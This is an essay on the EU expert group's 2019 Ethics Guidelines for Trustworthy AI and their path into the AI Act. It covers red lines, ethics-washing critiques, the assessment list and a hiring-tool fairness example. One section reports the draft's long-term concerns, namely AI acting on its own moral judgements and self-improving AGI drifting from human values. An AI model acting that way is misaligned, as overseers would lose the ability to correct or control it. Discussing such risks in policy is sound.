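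Consensus gave the Commission a text with every member's name on it. Members had the right to refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion, but none of them used it, including Metzinger and Pachl. According to the first page, however, members may not agree with every statement in the text.

Metzinger's complaint that the document contains "no more non-negotiable ethical principles" goes a little too far. Smuha quotes a passage in the final text under which some fundamental rights, such as human dignity, are absolute and nobody may trade them off. Where no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, development and use of the system "should not proceed in that form". Metzinger acknowledged this in slides that the European Parliament published. But the passage names no use of AI to which it applies. A company selling a scoring system could decide that its own trade-offs were acceptable and carry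 on, which a list of red lines would have prevented.

The same experts soon took firmer positions. In their June 2019 recommendations, they opposed mass surveillance, lethal weapons and the rating of citizens, according to Agence Europe's *Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence takes a position on sensitive issues*. The recommendations were addressed to governments and EU institutions, and some members may have found limits easier to accept as advice to lawmakers than as rules for companies.

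### The footnote on long-term risks

The group said that one subsection of its December draft, on "potential longer-term concerns", had been "highly controversial" among members. The subsection gave three examples: AI with conscious experience, AI that forms its own moral judgements and acts on them, and artificial general intelligence (AGI) that improves itself without supervision. In notes, the group explained that conscious systems might suffer in large numbers, and that a self-improving system might drift away from human values even if its designers had built them in carefully. The group granted that all this seemed very distant and that the probability might be very low. But because the harm could be very high, it argued for keeping the risks in view and funding research to reduce the uncertainty.

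In the final text these examples appear only in a footnote, which says that many members thought them unrealistic. Smuha confirms that no other issue caused so much discussion, and that the members were still debating it in the last hour of their last meeting. She writes that most accepted that long-term risks deserved study, but they could not agree on whether these were real examples. The public comments were just as divided. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), recalled working with Metzinger late in the process on passages that did not make it into the final version.

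Klöver and Fanta report that two members, the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, had threatened to leave if the concerns stayed in. The article does not name a source for this claim and quotes neither of the two, so it is much weaker evidence than the statements by Metzinger and Pachl about the red lines. A threat from them would have carried weight because the draft took its five principles from the AI4People project, whose paper Floridi and Dignum had helped write. Both signed the final guidelines. Both were also academics, although Floridi had recently agreed to advise Google on ethics, so the dispute was not simply between companies and ethicists.

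The draft treated these risks as distant on the grounds that all AI was "still domain-specific". That was a fair description in 2018, but general-purpose models have since made it outdated. The members who wanted to keep the subsection now look more far-sighted than those who called its examples unrealistic.

### The charge of ethics washing

In April 2019 Metzinger published the article "Ethics washing made in Europe" in the Berlin newspaper Der Tagesspiegel. In his slides for the Parliament, he defined ethics washing as organising ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. The researcher Ben Wagner had already used the term in *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* (2018).

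Metzinger's view of the guidelines was more mixed than the title suggests. In extracts reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, he called the text "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague", and a compromise he was not proud of, but also "the best in the world on the subject". He praised its basis in European fundamental rights. He also objected to the idea of trustworthy AI, arguing that only people can be trustworthy and that a dishonest company with reliable technology will just do harm more effectively. The group had received the same criticism in the consultation, and answered in the final text that the term covers both a system and the people and organisations around it.

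On the main charge, the group had written in its December draft that the guidelines were not a substitute for regulation and were not meant to deter it. Smuha, who was defending work she had coordinated, argues that critics were blaming the wrong people, because the Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines and expert groups cannot make law. Many EU laws already applied to AI, the Commission was reviewing several of them, and the same experts later recommended considering binding rules. She also writes that nobody announced a moratorium on new regulation.

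That last point is only formally right, since Viola had told MEPs to expect no AI legislation in that Commission's term. He said so a month before the experts first met, which also counts against the strongest version of Metzinger's charge, because industry members can't have used the group to cause a delay the Commission had already decided on. They could still have used it to make the delay easier to accept and to keep clear prohibitions out of the first text that a later law might build on. The documents don't show whether any of them intended that.

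By 2020 Metzinger was criticising the Commission too. In *Und was ist mit der Ethik?*, he and Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher in the group, said they were disappointed with the Commission's White Paper on AI, a policy paper published that February. The article's introduction asks whether the group's ethicists had been only a fig leaf. An English version in Tagesspiegel Background, *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, said more directly that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts.

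## What the ethics guidelines ask for and how much of it became law

The expert group wrote its Guidelines of April 2019 for anyone who builds, sells or uses AI. The Guidelines define trustworthy AI, then move from four principles to seven requirements to an assessment list of practical questions. Following them was voluntary, but the AI Act of 2024 turned much of their content into binding duties for some systems. The Act also dealt with three of the four uses that members of the group had wanted to prohibit. After amendments in July 2026, many of the duties, including those for hiring software, do not yet apply.

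### From a definition to seven requirements

The group defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. A lawful system complies with existing rules, an ethical one respects moral principles even where no law requires it, and a robust one works reliably enough to avoid accidental harm. The Guidelines cover only ethics and robustness, so a company could work through the whole document and still be breaking discrimination law. The European Commission's *Pilot the Assessment List of the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* says that they offer no guidance on complying with the law and create no legal rights or obligations.

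The group derived its four principles from fundamental rights. Respect for human autonomy means AI should not coerce, deceive or manipulate people. Prevention of harm covers physical and mental harm, with special attention to vulnerable people. Fairness includes a just distribution of benefits and burdens and a chance to contest decisions. Explicability means people can find out what a system is for and, as far as possible, why it reached a decision about them.

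These principles are too general to guide an engineer, so the group turned them into seven requirements, which the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) summarises roughly as follows:

- Human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions and supervise the system.
- Technical robustness and safety: the system is secure, accurate and reproducible, and has a fallback plan if something goes wrong.
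- Privacy and data governance: the organisation protects personal data, checks the quality of its data and controls access to it.
- Transparency: people know that they are dealing with AI and what its limits are, and can get an explanation suited to them.
- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system avoids unfair bias and is accessible to everyone, including people with disabilities.
- Societal and environmental well-being: the system benefits society and future generations and is environmentally sustainable.
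- Accountability: someone is responsible for the results, auditors can examine the system, and people it harms can obtain redress.

The requirements can conflict, as can the principles behind them. The group's example was predictive policing, which may reduce crime but involves surveillance that restricts liberty and privacy. The group said users should identify the values at stake, weigh the risks on the evidence and document their choice, but it did not rank the principles or provide a formula. Whoever decides should be accountable for the choice and keep it under review. Except on the few rights that the group treated as absolute, two companies could follow this procedure carefully and reach opposite decisions.

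Metzinger's objection that only people can be trustworthy applies to the whole scheme. Philosophers often distinguish trust from reliance. If we rely on a bridge and it fails, we are at most disappointed, but a friend we trust can betray us, because the friend has intentions and can take responsibility. On this view, "trustworthy AI" is a category mistake. The group replied that the term also covers the people and organisations around a system. This fits the guidelines' content reasonably well, since people carry out oversight, audits and redress.

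The word "trustworthy" still causes a practical problem, and "well-governed AI" would have been a more accurate name, though duller. In *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the Communication that accompanied the Guidelines, the European Commission hoped to establish "a brand of human-centric, trustworthy AI" that would help European companies compete. A brand encourages customers to check less, but several questions in the assessment list are meant to stop people from relying too much on a machine.

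### A hiring tool put through the list

Suppose a company receives 200 applications for a type of job and wants to rank them with software trained on its past hiring decisions. Three of the seven requirements show how the company could use the 2020 revision of the assessment list.

Under human agency and oversight, the company has to consider whether its recruiters might rely too heavily on the ranking, what procedures it has for preventing that, and whether the people overseeing the tool have been trained. It also has to choose a form of oversight. With a "human in the loop", a recruiter intervenes in every decision, which the European Commission called in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". With a "human on the loop", staff intervene during design and monitor how the tool works. A "human in command" can decide when to use the tool, override it or drop it. If the recruiter reads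 only the top 30 applications, the other 170 are rejected without anyone looking at them. Working through the list should make the company notice this, but the company decides whether it is acceptable.

The questions on fairness are harder. They include whether the data represent the people concerned, which definition of fairness the company uses, whether it considered others, and how it measures the result. Suppose half the applicants for a job are women, and 20 of the women and 40 of the men are qualified. The company will shortlist 30 of the qualified applicants. If it defines fairness as equal shortlisting rates for women and men, it picks 15 of each, so a qualified woman has a 75% chance and a qualified man 37.5%. If it defines fairness as equal chances for qualified applicants, it picks 10 women and 20 men, so every qualified applicant has a 50% chance. No shortlist of 30 qualified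 people can satisfy both definitions. The company can choose either one, measure it properly and give a good answer to every question.

*EU High Level Working Group Publishes Self Assessment for Trustworthy AI* (Choi, 2020) reproduces an accountability question for systems that can adversely affect individuals: "have redress by design mechanisms been put in place?" Redress by design means planning from the start how to detect and correct wrong results. A company with a complaints address could perhaps answer yes, but a rejected applicant who never learns how the system ranked applicants would hardly know what to complain about.

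Answering the list's questions helps a company that wants to find problems, because people have to write down choices that they might otherwise leave to a software supplier. It does much less to restrain other companies, because the list has no pass mark and nobody outside has to see the answers. Organisations may also select the parts they consider relevant, so they could leave out awkward questions.

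### What the Commission did with the text

In April 2019 the Commission said that it "supports" the seven requirements and encouraged companies to apply them, but it only welcomed the experts' wider work as "valuable input" for policy. It also wrote that the requirements should apply in proportion to an AI system's possible impact, since AI that suggests an unsuitable book is much less dangerous than AI that misdiagnoses a cancer. The later law grew out of this idea of matching requirements to risk.

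The experts went further in the policy recommendations they delivered that June, which numbered 33 according to the European Commission's *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. ALLAI's *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI* highlights their calls to ban mass scoring, define red lines together with stakeholders and review all EU laws relevant to AI. IIEA's *An EU Approach to AI* reports that the group also proposed sorting AI into "risk classes", with rules in proportion to the risk, and advised against giving AI systems legal personality. Access Now's *European Union more big words on AI but where are the actions* applauded the proposed ban on scoring but objected that the overriding aim was to get AI into use as fast as possible.

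Meanwhile, the Commission ran the promised trial of the assessment list from 26 June to 1 December 2019. Participants could fill in a survey or share good practice on the European AI Alliance. DataEthics' *New assessment list for trustworthy AI* reports that the group also held fifty in-depth interviews with selected companies. More than 350 stakeholders took part. The Commission later wrote that over 350 organisations had "tested" the list, but that word may be too strong, because participants could fill in the survey without running a real product through every question. Participants also chose to register, so the trial probably attracted organisations that already took ethics seriously.

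The feedback was mostly about usability. In *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, the High-Level Expert Group on AI named four areas for improvement: feasibility, content, structure, and the relation to existing rules and good practice. The revised list of 17 July 2020 was shorter, with fewer overlaps and fewer adjectives open to interpretation. It also separated legal obligations from recommendations more clearly, which had been difficult because the Guidelines did not address the law. The group released the list as a document and as a prototype web tool. The trial improved the list, but it collected people's opinions of the questions, so it can't establish whether any company changed a product because of them.

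The voluntary exercise did affect policy. In its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, published in February 2020, the European Commission said a "key result" of the feedback was that existing law already reflected a number of the requirements but, in many sectors, did not specifically cover transparency, traceability and human oversight. The Commission used this gap to support its case for a new framework of binding rules, aimed mainly at high-risk uses.

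### What reached the AI Act

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. In the explanatory memorandum, it wrote that it had derived the minimum requirements for high-risk AI from the Guidelines and that more than 350 organisations had piloted them. This is the most direct evidence of the Guidelines' influence on the Act, although the Commission had an interest in presenting its law as well tested.

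The text of the Act supports the claim in part. Providers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, check their data for bias, keep logs and technical documentation, give users clear instructions, make human oversight possible, and ensure accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Most of the seven requirements are recognisable in these obligations. But the enforcement method comes from EU product safety law, under which a manufacturer assesses a product against set requirements before selling it. Risk management and technical documentation were normal in that field long before the Guidelines, so the experts can't take all the credit for them. The requirement least reflected in the Act is societal and environmental well-being, which is left largely to voluntary codes of conduct.

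The Act also mentions the Guidelines by name in its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose but impose no duties. Recital 27 lists and briefly defines all seven requirements, but calls them "non-binding ethical principles". It recommends that developers apply them where possible and that voluntary codes of conduct be based on them. So the Act makes some of their content compulsory for high-risk systems, while the complete set remains advice for everyone.

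The red lines fared better in the law than they had in the Guidelines. The Act treats each of Metzinger's four examples differently:

| Proposed red line | Treatment in the AI Act | In application since |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research on autonomous weapons | Outside the Act, which excludes AI used solely for military, defence or national security purposes | Never |
| Citizen scoring | Banned if it leads to certain kinds of unfair treatment | February 2025 |
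| Automated identification by face | Live use by police in public places banned, with exceptions | February 2025 |
| AI that hides what it is | Allowed, but people must be told that they are dealing with AI | August 2026 |

The European Commission had already excluded military AI from the White Paper. Defence is mostly a matter for national governments, so this law was never likely to include a general ban on AI weapons, whatever the experts had written.

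The Act's ban on scoring people is wider than the flat prohibition in the group's 2018 draft because it covers private companies as well as governments. It is also narrower, because it bans scoring people on their behaviour or personal characteristics only if the score leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to worse treatment in an unrelated part of life. A city that refused housing to people because of their parking fines would probably break the law, but a bank could generally still rate borrowers on relevant financial records.

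The Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, but the exceptions leave it far short of the flat prohibition Metzinger had in mind. Police may use it to search for missing persons and victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. A member state must first pass a law allowing this, and a court or independent authority must normally approve each use beforehand. The ban doesn't cover searching recorded footage afterwards, which the Act treats as high-risk. The Act also prohibits building face databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras.

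For covert AI, a red line and a duty to disclose differ less. A chatbot presented as human breaks the Act unless it is obviously AI, with an exception for some systems that the law authorises for detecting crime. Lawmakers also banned practices outside the four examples, such as inferring employees' emotions at work for anything other than medical or safety reasons.

### Which duties apply in December 2026

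An amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for high-risk AI built into products to 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, was that companies needed technical standards and guidance before they had to comply.

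The stand-alone group includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The company with the hiring tool therefore has another year before the Act obliges it to keep logs, test for bias or arrange human oversight, though the GDPR and anti-discrimination laws still apply to it. The postponement also covers Pachl's 2018 example of a bank refusing a loan based on a machine's rating. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendments extend the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. This should make fairness easier to test, because a company can't easily find out whether its tool disadvantages an ethnic minority if it has no data on ethnicity.

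Other parts of the Act do apply. The original bans took effect in February 2025, and duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI models followed that August. The disclosure rules have applied since August 2026. Two further changes took effect on 2 December (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The Act now bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Generative systems that were on the market before August must now mark their output in a machine-readable way.

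Binding rules also affect company behaviour more visibly than the trial of the assessment list did. In August, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that the AI company Anthropic had set out how it would mark text from its model Claude as the new transparency duties took effect. Transparency was already one of the seven requirements in 2019, but at that time companies could ignore it without risking a fine.

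### Did the voluntary stage delay the law?

The dates give some support to the charge that voluntary rules postpone binding ones, known as ethics washing. The rules for hiring tools will apply more than eight and a half years after the Guidelines came out. Applicants whom a biased tool rejects before then can't rely on the Act's high-risk duties.

Most of that time, however, came after the Commission had decided to legislate. The Guidelines came out only two years before the proposal of April 2021. Parliament and the Council then took about three years to agree on the Act, and the remaining three and a half years are the transition period and the postponement of 2026. The missing standards also suggest that a law written in 2018 would have had a similar problem, because someone would still have had to turn "appropriate oversight" into tests that engineers can carry out.

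The voluntary stage may have delayed legislation less than critics feared, but it did not prompt the EU to legislate. Ursula von der Leyen promised AI legislation in July 2019, before she took office as Commission president and before the trial of the list had produced its results. The experts' work gave the new Commission much of the content for that law.
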